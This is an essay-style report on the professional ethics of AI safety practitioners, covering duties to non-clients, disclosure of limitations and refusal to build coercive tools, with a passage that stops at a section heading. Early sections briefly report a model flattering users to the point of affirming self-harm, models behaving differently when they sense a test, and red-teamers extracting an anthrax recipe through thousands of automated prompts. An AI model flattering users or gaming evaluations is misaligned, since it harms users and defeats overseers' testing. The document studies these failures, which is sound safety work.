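# The professional ethics of AI safety work: duties to outsiders, honesty about limitations, duties to colleagues, and refusing to build coercive tools

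## What AI safety practitioners do, and what a professional duty adds

In this report, an AI safety practitioner is someone whose job is to find, measure or reduce the harm an AI system may do, such as by testing, aligning or securing it. Like medical, legal and engineering ethics, the professional ethics of AI safety concerns what practitioners owe to others because of their job. Employers, and often practitioners themselves, tend to judge the work by whether it is technically sound, for example whether a test measured the right thing or a filter blocks what it should. Professional ethics also concerns the people the work affects, most of whom did not hire the practitioner and will never read a test report.

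### The work, and who pays for it

A large part of the job is evaluation, which means testing what a model can do and what it will do. A model may be able to write working attack code and still decline nearly every time someone asks, so a tester has to measure the ability and the tendency separately. Some evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. Others are uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines them as comparisons between people who attempt a task with an AI model and people who attempt it without one.

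None of these methods can show that a model is safe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) states that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability, and that the worst behaviour a tester finds is only a lower bound on the worst the model might do. In one of its examples, OpenAI's tests in April 2025 reportedly missed how readily GPT-4o flattered its users, to the point of affirming self-harm. A newer problem is that some models pick up on signs of a test and behave differently. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, saw so much of this in a Claude 4.6 model that it concluded its own evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

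Red-teamers attack a system to find its faults before someone else does. In the spring of 2026, four specialists at Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax, as The New York Times reported in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The chatbot refused at first, but after they sent it thousands of automated prompts, it eventually produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The institute passes findings like this to the company that makes the chatbot, which tries to fix the fault. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of testing methods, distinguishes red-teaming from benchmarking because red-teamers change the test as they discover new attacks, whereas a benchmark is fixed.

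Practitioners also change the models themselves. In alignment training, they teach a model to behave as people intend, for instance by having people rate its answers and rewarding it for the kind that score well. They add safeguards, such as a filter on a chatbot's output or the removal of dangerous material from its training data. Safeguards that work can still be fragile. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that data filtering was effective and selective for protein models whose parameters anyone can download, but that further training by a user might undo it.

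Published research gives a somewhat different picture of the job. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract, and found 2,182 on AI safety. Just over a third were about interpretability, the attempt to understand what goes on inside a model. Another 37% were about red-teaming or alignment training, and 11 papers were about tests for dangerous capabilities. That last number surely understates how much of this testing goes on, since evaluators publish a lot of their results only on their own websites.

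Some AI safety practitioners work on safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Others work for governments, among which Britain has gone furthest. Its AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and by December 2025 it had tested more than 30 advanced models. But it has no regulatory power, and companies do not tell its researchers how they train their models. Its American counterpart will get about $10 million in 2026, according to The New York Times. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have set up similar bodies. There are also independent evaluators such as METR, which tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites that evaluation. Universities employ many of the remaining practitioners.

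Whoever hires or directs the practitioner is the client, and that includes an employer. A non-client is anyone the work affects who neither commissioned it nor pays for it. For a red-teamer at an AI company, the company is the client, and a stranger whom a home-made weapon might kill is a non-client. Technical responsibility is the duty to do an assigned task correctly and competently. A professional duty is one that comes with practising an occupation and that an employer's instructions do not cancel. (People dispute whether AI work is a profession at all.)

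### A perfect measurement

Technical responsibility and professional duty can differ greatly, as an invented case shows. A company is building a camera system for a police force. The cameras scan a protest march, and software compares each face with a police list of people suspected of violence at earlier marches. Officers stop and question anyone the software flags. The company asks an engineer to measure the error rate.

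The engineer does this without error. The company supplies recordings in which everyone's identity is known. The system wrongly flags 1% of the people who are not on the list and misses 10% of those who are. The sample is big enough, the code is correct, and a second engineer gets the same figures.

Now suppose the system scans a march of 50,000 people, 50 of whom are on the list. It catches 45 of the 50, but it also flags 1% of the other 49,950, which is about 500 people. Officers therefore stop about 545 marchers, and only 45 of them, or about 8%, are on the list. The engineer's 1% is still correct, because the company asked how often the system errs among the people it scans. A marcher who is stopped would want to know how often it errs among the people it flags, which is about 11 times in 12.

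Those 500 people are clearly non-clients. Some will lose an hour, some will be searched, and some will stay at home next time. Perhaps the engineer owes them the two minutes it takes to work out the eleven-in-twelve figure, even though nobody asked for it, and perhaps also some effort to ensure that people the system flags by mistake can contest the flag. A specification for measuring an error rate does not cover either.

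Disclosing limitations means telling those who rely on a system what it cannot do, what nobody tested and how uncertain the results are. Suppose all the test recordings came from daytime streets, but the march will run past dusk, in the rain, with half the crowd in scarves. The engineer notes this on page nine of a report to the company, whose brochure prints "1% error". The officer on the street, who has to decide how much to trust an alert, has seen only the brochure, so the warning has not reached the person relying on the system. Safety benchmarks differ in what they prohibit, how many attacks they allow and how they score an answer, as *EvalSafetyGap* points out, so a score means little without its protocol. But practitioners should not tell everyone everything. The British institute keeps much of its research private, and some findings, such as how to get an anthrax recipe from a chatbot,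 would be dangerous to publish.

A colleague on the same team says she will not work on the system, and the manager asks the engineer to take over her share. The engineer could decline, accept, or accept but speak up for her when the manager calls her difficult. It isn't obvious which of these decency requires of someone who doesn't share her objection. Her refusal (declining to do a piece of work on ethical grounds, with or without resigning) has made the engineer's response a moral choice too.

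Another question is whether anyone should build the system at all. It is a coercive tool, meaning a system whose intended use is to make people comply through force, threat or surveillance. The term leaves open whether the use is legitimate. Violence at marches hurts people, including marchers, and a police force may have a lawful and decent reason to look for those who caused it last time. It may also have a list full of people whose only offence was to organise the previous march. Measuring the system's error rate would not distinguish these uses, because the rate would be the same for both lists.

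### Done well, and worth doing

If the engineer's team improved the software until it made no mistakes, it would flag exactly the people on the police list, at every march and in any weather. That would not settle whether the police should be questioning those people at a protest. If the list is a bad one, the perfect system would be worse than the clumsy one, because nobody on the list would slip through. Professional duty therefore differs in kind from technical responsibility. Technical responsibility concerns whether the engineer did the task well, while professional duty concerns whether the engineer should do it, for whom, and who must know about the result.

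Systems engineers have a distinction that comes close. In the glossary that Casper and Mindermann provide, verification is the question "did I build the system right?" and validation is the question "did I build the right system?" Validation covers much more than checking for bugs, but it still falls short because the glossary defines the right system as one that meets the needs of "the user, developer, or society". Because of the "or", a system can count as right if it serves the police force (the user) and the company (the developer), even if it is wrong for the crowd, which is part of society.

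The two kinds of duty also overlap, since bad testing is itself an ethical failure. Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger, in the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety* (2023), give the example of the pulse oximeter, a device that estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood. Its designers did not ensure that it was accurate on darker skin, and during the COVID pandemic it routinely failed to detect dangerously low oxygen in darker-skinned patients. They make the same point about cars. Engineers designed seatbelts and crash-test dummies around the average male body, and women died in crashes at much higher rates. These failures were more than technical, because people trusted a measurement that was poor for them in particular and came to harm. If the protest engineer had tested only on light-skinned faces and reported a single figure for everyone, that would be both a bad measurement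 and a wrong to the people it misdescribes.

Competence is part of professional duty, but not all of it. Some disclosure is simply good technique. Casper and Mindermann want every evaluation report to document the version of the system, the test environment, the criteria for success and the assumptions that link the test to real risk. An engineer who leaves out the daylight recordings has written a poor report by purely technical standards, but those standards don't determine who gets to read it.

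The engineer has a much stronger case for telling people about the daylight recordings than for settling whether the system should exist. Legislatures and courts decide what the police may do, nobody elected the engineer, and a society in which technicians veto lawful policy has problems of its own. A sceptic might conclude that none of this is the engineer's business. But legislatures and courts can only weigh what they know, and at the start the engineer may be the only person who knows about the recordings.

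### The neighbouring field of AI ethics

Another reply is that a different department handles these questions. Universities and conferences often treat "AI ethics" and "AI safety" as separate fields, and on this view engineers take the measurements while ethicists consider the people affected. Both fields took shape from the mid-2010s, and *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes ethics as the one centred on the experience of affected communities.

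Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, mapped 3,550 papers, about half from AI ethics and half from AI safety. The ethics papers focus on injustice, racial disparity, facial recognition and recourse (a person's means of challenging an automated decision), while the safety papers focus on catastrophic risk, technical bugs, hidden "backdoor" attacks and inputs unlike anything in the training data. Ethics researchers often involve affected people in the research itself, which safety researchers hardly ever do. Both fields try to explain why a model gave the answer it did, but ethics researchers mostly want explanations so that someone can be held accountable for a failure, and safety researchers want them to prevent the failure.

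AI safety and AI ethics still overlap a lot. Researchers in both fields worry about opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and deliberate misuse, and both do red-teaming. The mapping also has weaknesses. One person labelled the papers, working from titles and abstracts. The ethics papers came from two conferences, while many of the safety papers came from the websites of selected labs and researchers, so some of the contrast may reflect the choice of sources.

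Silva separates safety from ethics more sharply. Only 11% of the safety papers in that count mention harm to people or social groups, against 78% of the ethics papers. The gap is partly a result of the counting rules, under which a mention of catastrophic risk does not count as harm to people. A paper on preventing an engineered pandemic could therefore score zero. The same scheme would classify the protest system's purpose and the engineer's test of it differently. Research on surveillance and policing goes under ethics, where it makes up 27 papers out of 4,226, while a study of how reliably a narrow system performs goes under neither ethics nor safety.

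*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) sets out the complaint each side has about the other. Critics of safety work say that its attention to remote catastrophes draws money and talent away from people who are suffering harm now. Critics of ethics work say that a call for "justice" gives an engineer little to implement. The second complaint has some merit, but in the protest case justice might require not shipping the product, which is very easy to implement.

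The two communities also don't mix much. Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of collaborations on papers stay within one field or the other. Co-authorship is a rough guide to who talks to whom in an office, but it suggests that an engineer who wants to pass the question of the protesters to a specialist may not know one.

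## The arguments for duties to people who are not clients

Everyone, whatever their job, has a duty not to assault or defraud the protest marchers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* calls duties like this natural duties, which people owe to all persons simply as persons, and contrasts them with the special obligations people have to friends, relatives, colleagues and anyone to whom they have made a promise. The engineer in the camera case has a special obligation to the company, having promised to work in return for a salary, but has made no promise to the marchers. If the engineer owes them more than a passer-by does, something about the job has to explain it. Philosophers have looked for the explanation in an agreement among professionals, in a bargain with society, and in the marchers' exposure to harm.

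### An agreement among engineers

On the night of 27 January 1986, Robert Lund had to decide whether to approve launching the space shuttle Challenger. Lund was vice-president for engineering at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets in segments and sealed the joints with O-rings. The rings had eroded on earlier flights, worst of all after the coldest launch, and hardly anyone had tested them below 40°F. The forecast was close to freezing. Lund's engineers unanimously recommended against launching, and he agreed. NASA pressed Thiokol to reconsider, and Lund changed his mind after his boss asked him to think like a manager rather than an engineer. The next morning the shuttle exploded and all seven astronauts died.

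The philosopher Michael Davis built an account of professional duty around this case in "Thinking Like an Engineer" (1991). Luegenbiehl and Davis (1992), in *Engineering Codes of Ethics*, take students through much the same argument, which runs roughly like this:

1. A profession is a group of people who cooperate because they can serve some ideal better together than alone. For engineers, the ideal is something like safe and useful objects.
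2. Every now and then, an employer will ask an engineer for something profitable that puts other people at risk.
3. An engineer who objects alone has only personal qualms to offer, and the employer can hire someone without them.
4. If engineers generally put public safety first, such a replacement is hard to find. Every engineer gains from this, both at work and as someone who uses what other engineers build.
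5. Anyone who practises as an engineer enjoys that protection, so it is fair to expect them to keep the rule that provides it.

This applies to Lund even if he never promised anything. Davis, in *ethics and engineering*, writes that the profession never accepts the excuse "I didn't promise", because people commit themselves to the code when they claim to be engineers. Pleading that his job and Thiokol's future were at stake would not excuse Lund either, because every engineer under pressure can plead that, and a rule with that exception would protect nobody.

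Modern engineering codes put the safety of "the public" first, which leaves open who the public is. Luegenbiehl and Davis reject the reading on which a hazard must threaten everyone more or less equally, because then one that struck only people with bad lungs wouldn't count. In the 1991 article, Davis defines the public as people who lack the information, technical knowledge or time to protect themselves from what engineers do for their clients. The astronauts qualify, since nobody had told them about the argument over the O-rings. So do the marchers, who have never heard of the daylight recordings.

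However, this argument explains how Lund wronged other engineers, whose shared practice he undermined. It explains less well how he wronged the astronauts, who were never party to the agreement. Similarly, a marcher whom the police stopped by mistake would presumably think that the marcher, rather than the engineering profession, had been wronged.

Davis also attaches a condition that matters a lot for AI. Lund had a professional reason to follow the code only if engineers generally did put safety first. Luegenbiehl and Davis take the unanimous vote of Lund's engineers as evidence that engineers did so. For AI safety practitioners, the equivalent evidence would be that the engineer who checked the results would support the engineer who insisted on printing the eleven-in-twelve figure, and that a replacement would insist on it too.

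### A bargain with society

A more familiar account treats professional ethics as one side of a trade. Society lets professionals run their own affairs, even though the public cannot check what they know, and often gives them prestige, high pay and the sole right to do certain work. In return, they undertake to put the public ahead of themselves. On this account, professionals who accept the privileges have duties even to people who never hired them.

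The history of medicine fits this fairly well. As the law professor Chinmayi Sharma recounts in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), perhaps half of Harvard's medical students in the mid-1800s could not write, and surgeons who dropped an instrument picked it up and kept using it. Patients sued in unprecedented numbers. Doctors responded by campaigning for compulsory licences, longer courses and harder entrance exams, and over time they won the public's trust.

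Engineering fits this argument less well. In 1912 the American Institute of Electrical Engineers adopted a code that put the client's or employer's interest first and made the engineer's duty to the public mostly one of educating it. If society recognized the profession in exchange for that code, the public gained very little. Luegenbiehl and Davis point out that early codes also spent a lot of space on how engineers should treat one another. Some banned engineers from replacing a colleague on a job, a rule that customers had reason to dislike. They add that society's approval cannot make a rule right, since laws once upheld slavery.

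The exchange of professional privileges for duties to the public has barely begun for AI safety practitioners. They have no protected title, no exclusive right to test models and no power to discipline one another, so they could fairly reply that they never received the privileges that are supposed to justify those duties. But people do rely on their work. A police officer trusts an alert partly because somebody tested the system, even though the tester never signed any commitment.

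### Who is exposed, and who can help

The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in *Vulnerabilities and Responsibilities* (1985) that this kind of reliance can create a duty on its own, without a promise or a bargain. He starts from duties that almost everyone accepts, to family, friends, clients and compatriots, and rejects the traditional explanation that people took them on voluntarily. Some of his evidence comes from the professions. As the blog essay *Professional Responsibilities* summarises it, a pure contract would let doctor and patient negotiate any terms they liked, yet the terms are mostly standard. A doctor may choose patients but has to respond in an emergency. A therapist who wants to drop a client has to give notice and allow the client time to find someone else. Goodin's explanation is that the client depends on the professional's knowledge for something basic, such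 as health, and cannot easily get it any other way.

If dependence creates the duty in those cases, it should create one wherever it occurs. In *Protecting the Vulnerable*, Goodin therefore extends the duty to everyone who is especially vulnerable to a person's choices, even if that person made no commitment to them. The duty grows with the degree of vulnerability.

Vulnerability in this sense always involves a particular threat and a particular person who could cause or avert it. Another essay on the same blog, *The Vulnerability Principle*, gives the example of an airline passenger who stops breathing. Everyone on board might wish to help, but the responsibility falls most heavily on those who know how to resuscitate someone, and a philosopher who doesn't know how may have an excuse. In the camera case, the threat is a wrongful stop, and the engineer's special ability is knowing that about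 11 in 12 flags will be wrong and that every test recording came from daytime streets. The police chief could do far more to protect the marchers but doesn't know this, so the responsibility falls most heavily on the engineer until the engineer tells the chief.

Panitch and Horne, in *Vulnerability, Health Care, and Need*, object that vulnerability is a "middle-man". They argue that to be vulnerable is only to be at risk of some harm, so the harm is what obliges people to act, and vulnerability adds nothing. Their target is the use of vulnerability to justify the welfare state, and they accept that it helps to explain personal duties towards people who depend on us. Even if they are right about the source of the duty, we still need to know whose duty it is. A wrongful stop is equally bad whoever could have prevented it, but Goodin's account gives a reason to pick out the engineer from the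 millions of people who would also prefer that it didn't happen.

A bigger worry is how far the duty extends. A red-teamer who gets an anthrax recipe out of a chatbot has found a flaw that puts nearly everyone alive at risk, but the red-teamer can't owe each of eight billion people what a doctor owes a patient. The duty has to require little effort, be widely shared, or both. Telling the company about the flaw takes little effort, but making sure the company fixes it could take a career. Goodin's principle alone doesn't settle where between the two the duty ends.

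### Loyalty to the employer

Many practitioners would object that their first loyalty is to whoever employs them. The philosophical version of this view is role morality, which holds that an occupational role can permit or require conduct that people would judge differently by ordinary moral standards. Lawyers have developed this view in the most detail. On what the philosopher David Luban calls the standard conception, a lawyer fights for the client with extreme zeal and bears no responsibility for the client's goals or for the lawful means of reaching them. Luban's *The adversary system excuse* (2009) opens with a blunt statement of the idea, that "the lawyer is a technician".

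One of Luban's examples is Spaulding v. Zimmerman, a 1962 Minnesota case in which the defence in a personal injury suit learned that the plaintiff had an aneurysm that could kill him. The plaintiff did not know, and the defence settled the claim without telling him. The court later let him reopen the settlement, but it did not find that the defence lawyers had a duty to tell him.

The legal scholar Stephen Pepper defends lawyers' loyalty to their clients on democratic grounds. As *The Role of Attorney Conscience* explains, Pepper argues that legislatures, courts and agencies answer to the public in a way that private lawyers do not. A lawyer who turns away lawful business for moral reasons substitutes private judgment for the judgment of those institutions. If enough lawyers did so, an unelected "oligarchy of lawyers" would decide what people may do. Pepper's argument applies easily to the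 camera case, where it implies that an engineer who limits false alarms is making policy if the legislature has allowed face recognition at marches without setting such a limit.

Luban replies in the 1988 book *Lawyers and Justice* that an excuse of this kind is only as strong as the institution behind it. The lawyer justifies an act by a duty of the role, the duty by the role, the role by the adversary system, and the adversary system by the good it does. Luban finds the last step weak in civil cases because the system is tolerable but not very good at finding the truth. It can therefore excuse only minor departures from ordinary morality, which don't include letting a stranger die of an aneurysm. Criminal defence is different because the lawyer protects a relatively weak individual against a powerful state. In ordinary civil work, Luban wants lawyers to share responsibility for what they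 help clients do. They should first try to talk a client out of a bad aim, and in some cases they may even act against the client.

Edmundson (1990) thinks Luban draws the line between civil and criminal cases too sharply. In *Lawyers' Justice*, a review of Luban's book, he argues that civil courts also keep the peace, partly by giving each side a lawyer who fights as hard as the litigant would have. Zeal in civil cases may therefore deserve some of the protection Luban reserves for criminal defence. Edmundson also complains that Luban's view gives the lawyer's role itself almost no weight.

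Whichever of them is right, the engineer has a much weaker excuse than the lawyer. A lawyer's zeal is tolerable because the other side also has a lawyer and a judge hears both. When the engineer reports a 1% error rate to the company, the marchers have no engineer of their own, and no judge reads page nine. Luban supports zealous criminal defence because it protects the weak against the strong, and here that reason favours the marchers.

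Role morality offers a good argument for keeping the raw findings of safety work confidential. A company that expects its testers to publish everything they find may stop commissioning hard tests, and then nobody learns about the faults. But this is a poor argument for letting police officers rely on a brochure.

### What medicine has and AI lacks

Davis, Goodin and Luban all base their arguments on old professions, and AI development may be too different from those professions for the arguments to apply. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) makes the best-known case for this. By then, at least 84 public and private initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and many had converged on principles close to those of medical ethics. The European Commission's expert group, for example, chose respect for autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability.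 Mittelstadt argues that such principles work in medicine only because certain conditions support them, and that AI development lacks four of these conditions.

One difference between medicine and AI development is that doctors, despite their disagreements, all work for the patient's health. The law backs this aim with fiduciary duties, meaning duties to put another person's interests first. AI development has no equivalent of the patient. Developers, users and affected people often want different things, so ethical decisions become a contest between their interests. Companies and their employees owe their main fiduciary duty to shareholders, and a developer who puts the public first often suffers for it personally.

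AI also lacks medicine's history of revising its standards over centuries, often after atrocities. The Nuremberg Code followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report followed the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left men with syphilis untreated. AI developers come from many disciplines and may never see the people they harm, and it is rarely possible to trace a fault to one person. The big computing societies' codes are shorter and more theoretical than medicine's.

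Principles also have to be turned into practice. Hospitals have ethics committees, precedents and policies that translate "respect autonomy" into decisions about particular cases. Words such as "fairness" and "dignity" have several defensible meanings with different practical implications, so agreement on the word is little evidence of agreement on what to do. Each step from principle to norm to technical requirement needs its own justification. The methods that existed in 2019 for building values into software had mostly been tried in universities, where there was no pressure to release products quickly.

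Finally, a negligent doctor may face a malpractice suit or lose the licence to practise, whereas a member expelled from one of the computing societies can keep working. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis in which having a code made no measurable difference to people's behaviour unless their organisation built the code into its culture and enforced it.

Mittelstadt was writing about AI developers in general, and his four objections do not all apply equally to AI safety practitioners in 2026, who are a narrower group. The lack of a common aim is less of a problem for them, because their job is to find and reduce harm. They still have no fiduciary duty to the people at risk. But a doctor owes that duty to the patient, who is the client. An AI engineer with a doctor's duties would owe loyalty to the company or the user, and those duties would still not cover the marcher.

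The objection about history still holds. In *Mapping the Responsible AI Profession, A Field in Formation* (2025), Tess Buckley of techUK reported that responsible-AI work in Britain lacked clear roles, career paths and standard training, and that some people compared it to privacy work twenty years earlier. The report comes from a trade association and covers chief ethics officers as well as technical staff, so it is only indirect evidence about red-teamers. Still, red-teamers are probably not much better organised.

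Methods have improved most. Practitioners can now choose from many benchmarks, red-teaming techniques and reporting templates, few of which existed in 2019. But these are methods of measurement, and they do not show how to put contested principles into practice. The engineer can measure the false-alarm rate to three decimal places and still not know how many innocent people the police may fairly stop to find 45 suspects.

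Accountability has changed for companies but hardly at all for individuals. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 put safety duties on firms that develop the most capable models, and firms that ignore these duties can be fined. Testers are not licensed, so they cannot lose a licence for signing off on a careless evaluation.

AI safety is not a profession by Mittelstadt's standard. It could already be one by Davis's, because Davis regards licences and public recognition as trappings and asks only whether people cooperate in serving an ideal. Goodin's argument doesn't depend on who is right, because the marchers are exposed to what the engineer knows whether or not the engineer belongs to a profession. A profession would add help for an engineer who speaks up.

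Mittelstadt also warns that professional ethics directs attention to bad individuals and away from bad business models. His recommendations therefore include an ethics of organisations. They also include licences for developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police.

### Licensing AI engineers

Sharma develops the idea of licences in detail and blames harmful AI on engineers who either don't know how to build better systems or have employers who tell them not to. During the COVID pandemic, developers produced hundreds of diagnostic and forecasting tools, some of which they built, tested and deployed within four weeks. One review of 62 tools for reading chest scans found none fit for clinical use, though hospitals were already using some of the tools on patients.

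Sharma says professions usually develop in the same order. Universities settle on a common curriculum, graduates form associations that write codes, and eventually the field uses compulsory licences and disciplinary powers to control who may practise. AI has the beginnings of a common curriculum, although few degrees require a course in safety, security or ethics. Sharma wants a federal board to complete the process. The board would include members of the public, define who counts as an AI engineer, set technical and ethical standards, and punish breaches with penalties ranging from a fine to the loss of a licence. Sharma's model for the standards is the American psychiatrists' diagnostic manual, which thousands of experts developed over six years through reviews, field tests and public comment.

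Academic research and open-source work would not need a licence. Sharma also leaves the board to decide whether testing a model counts as AI engineering. That decision matters a good deal to AI safety practitioners, because if the board decided that testing doesn't count, it would license the people who build the camera system but not the person who measures it.

Licensed engineers would owe a duty to third parties. Courts once held that only a professional's own client could sue for bad work, but over the twentieth century they also let some outsiders sue, and a professional cannot escape that liability by contract. A disciplinary tribunal could go further than the courts. In 1981, two walkways collapsed at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. An engineer argued that the fault lay in someone else's part of the design, but the American Society of Civil Engineers decided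 that the engineer whose seal approves a design is responsible for all of its structure. Sharma would likewise hold whoever gives final approval to an AI product responsible for all of it, from data selection to red-teaming.

In exchange, engineers would get more legal protection. In an ordinary negligence case, a jury may decide that a whole industry's habits are careless, but in a malpractice case it has to judge the defendant by customary care, meaning what competent members of the profession actually do, as other experts describe it. Following a respectable minority view is also a defense. Sharma thinks this would protect careful engineers from angry juries and leave room for experiment.

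This protection can leave outsiders without a legal remedy. If testers customarily report the error rate the client asked for and put the caveats on page nine, then the engineer in the camera case met the standard of care, and a marcher who sued would lose.

The legal scholar Bryan Choi has argued that courts could treat software engineers as professionals in malpractice cases, but is sceptical about doing the same for AI engineers, because their field is young and has no consensus on standards. Sharma replies that these are reasons to professionalise, since the process would force engineers to agree on standards. That is a fair answer for the long run, but for now Choi seems to be right, at least about testing, because safety benchmarks still follow no common protocol. Until testers agree on one, experts for either side of a malpractice case could cite a respectable custom that supports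 their side.

Critics of licensing worry most about protectionism. Nearly a third of American workers are in licensed occupations, and cosmetologists need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. Sharma concedes that professions have abused licences by lowering their own standards, failing to punish members, and keeping competitors out. The proposed remedies are a well-funded board with as many outsiders as practising engineers, open disciplinary proceedings, enforcement by a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission, and antitrust suits against a board that misbehaves.

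These might work for a settled trade. In AI, much of the expertise is in a few companies, which would presumably supply many of the board's practising members and much of its advice. Some good red-teamers work outside those companies and don't have the relevant degree. If a licensing rule kept them out, the public would lose some of the people most likely to embarrass the companies.

### A court creates a duty to a stranger

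A professional can acquire a legal duty to a non-client without licensing reform. The standard example is Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California (1976). In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university hospital that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could readily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff, who was spending the summer in Brazil. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They released him because he seemed rational, and the psychologist's superior ordered no further action to confine him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family. Poddar killed her that October, and her parents sued.

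The law does not usually require anyone to control another person's behaviour or to warn the people it endangers. It makes an exception for special relationships, and the California Supreme Court held that the therapists' relationship with Poddar gave them a duty to Tarasoff, whom they had never met. The court ruled that a therapist who concludes, or by the standards of the profession should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that could mean warning the victim or telling the police. A dissenting judge, William Clark, feared that patients would stop confiding in therapists and that violence would increase as a result. Companies have a similar worry about testers disclosing what they learn.

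The duty was narrow because it depended on a foreseeable danger and a victim the therapists could identify. Four years later, the same court considered a case without an identifiable victim, Thompson v. County of Alameda (1980). A county had released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in the neighbourhood, and within a day he did. The court found no duty to warn, because he had threatened no particular child and a general warning to parents would have done little good. In 1985 California's legislature limited therapists' liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

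The marchers would fail this test because nobody can name in advance which of them will be harmed, even though the harm is far easier to predict than Poddar's crime. If the system's errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly flags fewer than 400 people in a crowd of 50,000 is only a few in a million, so hundreds of people will almost certainly be harmed. The mismatch is worse in larger populations. A fault that gives each of ten million users a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying would be expected to kill a thousand people. The test creates no duty to them because none is identifiable, though it creates one as soon as someone threatens a named woman.

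Other parts of the law do not require an identifiable victim. In MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co. (1916), a case that Sharma cites, a car's wheel collapsed and injured a man who had bought the car from a dealer. New York's highest court held that Buick owed care to anyone who would foreseeably use the car. Buick had made the dangerous car itself, whereas the therapists in Tarasoff had only failed to stop someone else. The camera system looks more like the Buick, since its own errors send officers after the wrong people. A chatbot that helps a user make anthrax is closer to Tarasoff, except that the tester cannot point to a patient, a threat or a victim.

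The case for requiring an identifiable victim is weaker in morality than in law. Courts want one partly because a warning to everyone is useless, and partly to limit liability. Neither reason counts for much against a duty to tell someone who can fix the problem. The engineer cannot usefully warn 50,000 marchers, but can tell the police force that 11 in 12 flags will be wrong. The red-teamer can tell the company about the recipe. Telling someone who can act would usually be enough, but it wasn't for Tarasoff. Her killer's psychologist told the police, and his superior then wanted the matter dropped.

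## The arguments for and against refusing to build coercive tools

The engineer's warning about false alarms is useful to a police chief who wants to find a few violent people, but not to one who wants to stop the marches, because 500 wrongful stops would help do that. If the chief wants that, the engineer has to decide whether to keep building the system. Supporters and opponents of refusal disagree partly about when a state may coerce anyone, and partly about what one person's refusal achieves.

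### What counts as coercion

Most philosophers who write about coercion start from a 1969 article by Robert Nozick. Suppose a police chief wants to keep a student away from a march. On Nozick's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* simplifies to six conditions, the chief coerces her if all of these are true:

1. The chief aims to keep her from marching.
2. He communicates something to her.
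3. He tells her that if she marches, he will do something that makes marching worse for her than staying at home, such as arresting her.
4. She finds this credible.
5. She doesn't march.
6. Part of her reason is to make the arrest less likely.

The third condition describes a threat, and a threat makes someone worse off than some baseline. Nozick's example is a slave owner who beats a slave every day and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does a certain task. The proposal is an offer compared with an ordinary day but a threat compared with how people ought to be treated, and surely a slave who does the task is coerced. Nozick let the victim's preference decide between the two baselines. Alan Wertheimer, in a 1987 book, used the moral one. In his account, a proposal coerces someone if it would leave them worse off than they ought to be, usually by violating their rights, and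 if they have no reasonable choice except to give in.

Wertheimer's test helps to explain why coercion excuses people and invalidates their consent, but it gives a counterintuitive result for the police. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* compares a robber who says "give me the money or I will shoot" with an officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot". Intuitively, both are coercing someone, but on a view like Wertheimer's only the robber is, because the officer has a right to make the threat. On such a view, calling the camera system coercive would already condemn it, leaving no room to ask whether the coercion was justified.

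Nozick's account leaves out physical force. By his definition, it isn't coercion if the chief's officers drag the student into a van or film her with a camera she doesn't know about. The philosopher Scott Anderson returns to the older idea that people coerce others when they use a power to enforce decisions about what those others do, through violence or the threat of it. This covers the van and also standing threats such as the criminal law, which may keep people from acts they never seriously considered. Anderson's account is the most useful for judging tools because a builder can know what a system will let its owner enforce long before anyone knows whose mind it will change.

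### When a state may coerce

Few philosophers think coercion is always wrong, because a society without it could not restrain violent people. Kant argued that the state may coerce someone to stop them from hindering another person's freedom, which would cover stopping a marcher who is about to throw a petrol bomb.

Philip Pettit distinguishes this kind of coercion from domination. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* (2003), he writes that others dominate you when they can interfere in your life more or less at will and with impunity, even if they never do. The subjects of a kindly despot, for example, still have to stay on his good side. Conversely, a state can coerce people without dominating them if its institutions force it to follow interests that citizens share. Its laws then restrict people only in the way that natural obstacles do.

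Pettit lists seven constraints that republicans have favoured, including a constitution, regular elections, general laws that also bind the legislators, and independent courts. Someone deciding whether to build a tool could reduce these to three questions about the power it would give: whether a legitimate body authorised it, whether due process binds the people who use it, and whether the people it is used on can challenge it. States meet these conditions to varying degrees, and none meets them perfectly. Pettit's 1997 book *Republicanism* gives special importance to challenge, describing democracy itself as government exposed to systematic contestation.

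Private parties can dominate people too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Roman tradition called domination by the state *imperium* and domination by private parties *dominium*. The same tool can enable both. If the camera company keeps the marchers' faces on its own servers and may sell access to anyone, good behaviour by the police does little to protect the marchers.

### Cameras, weapons and censors

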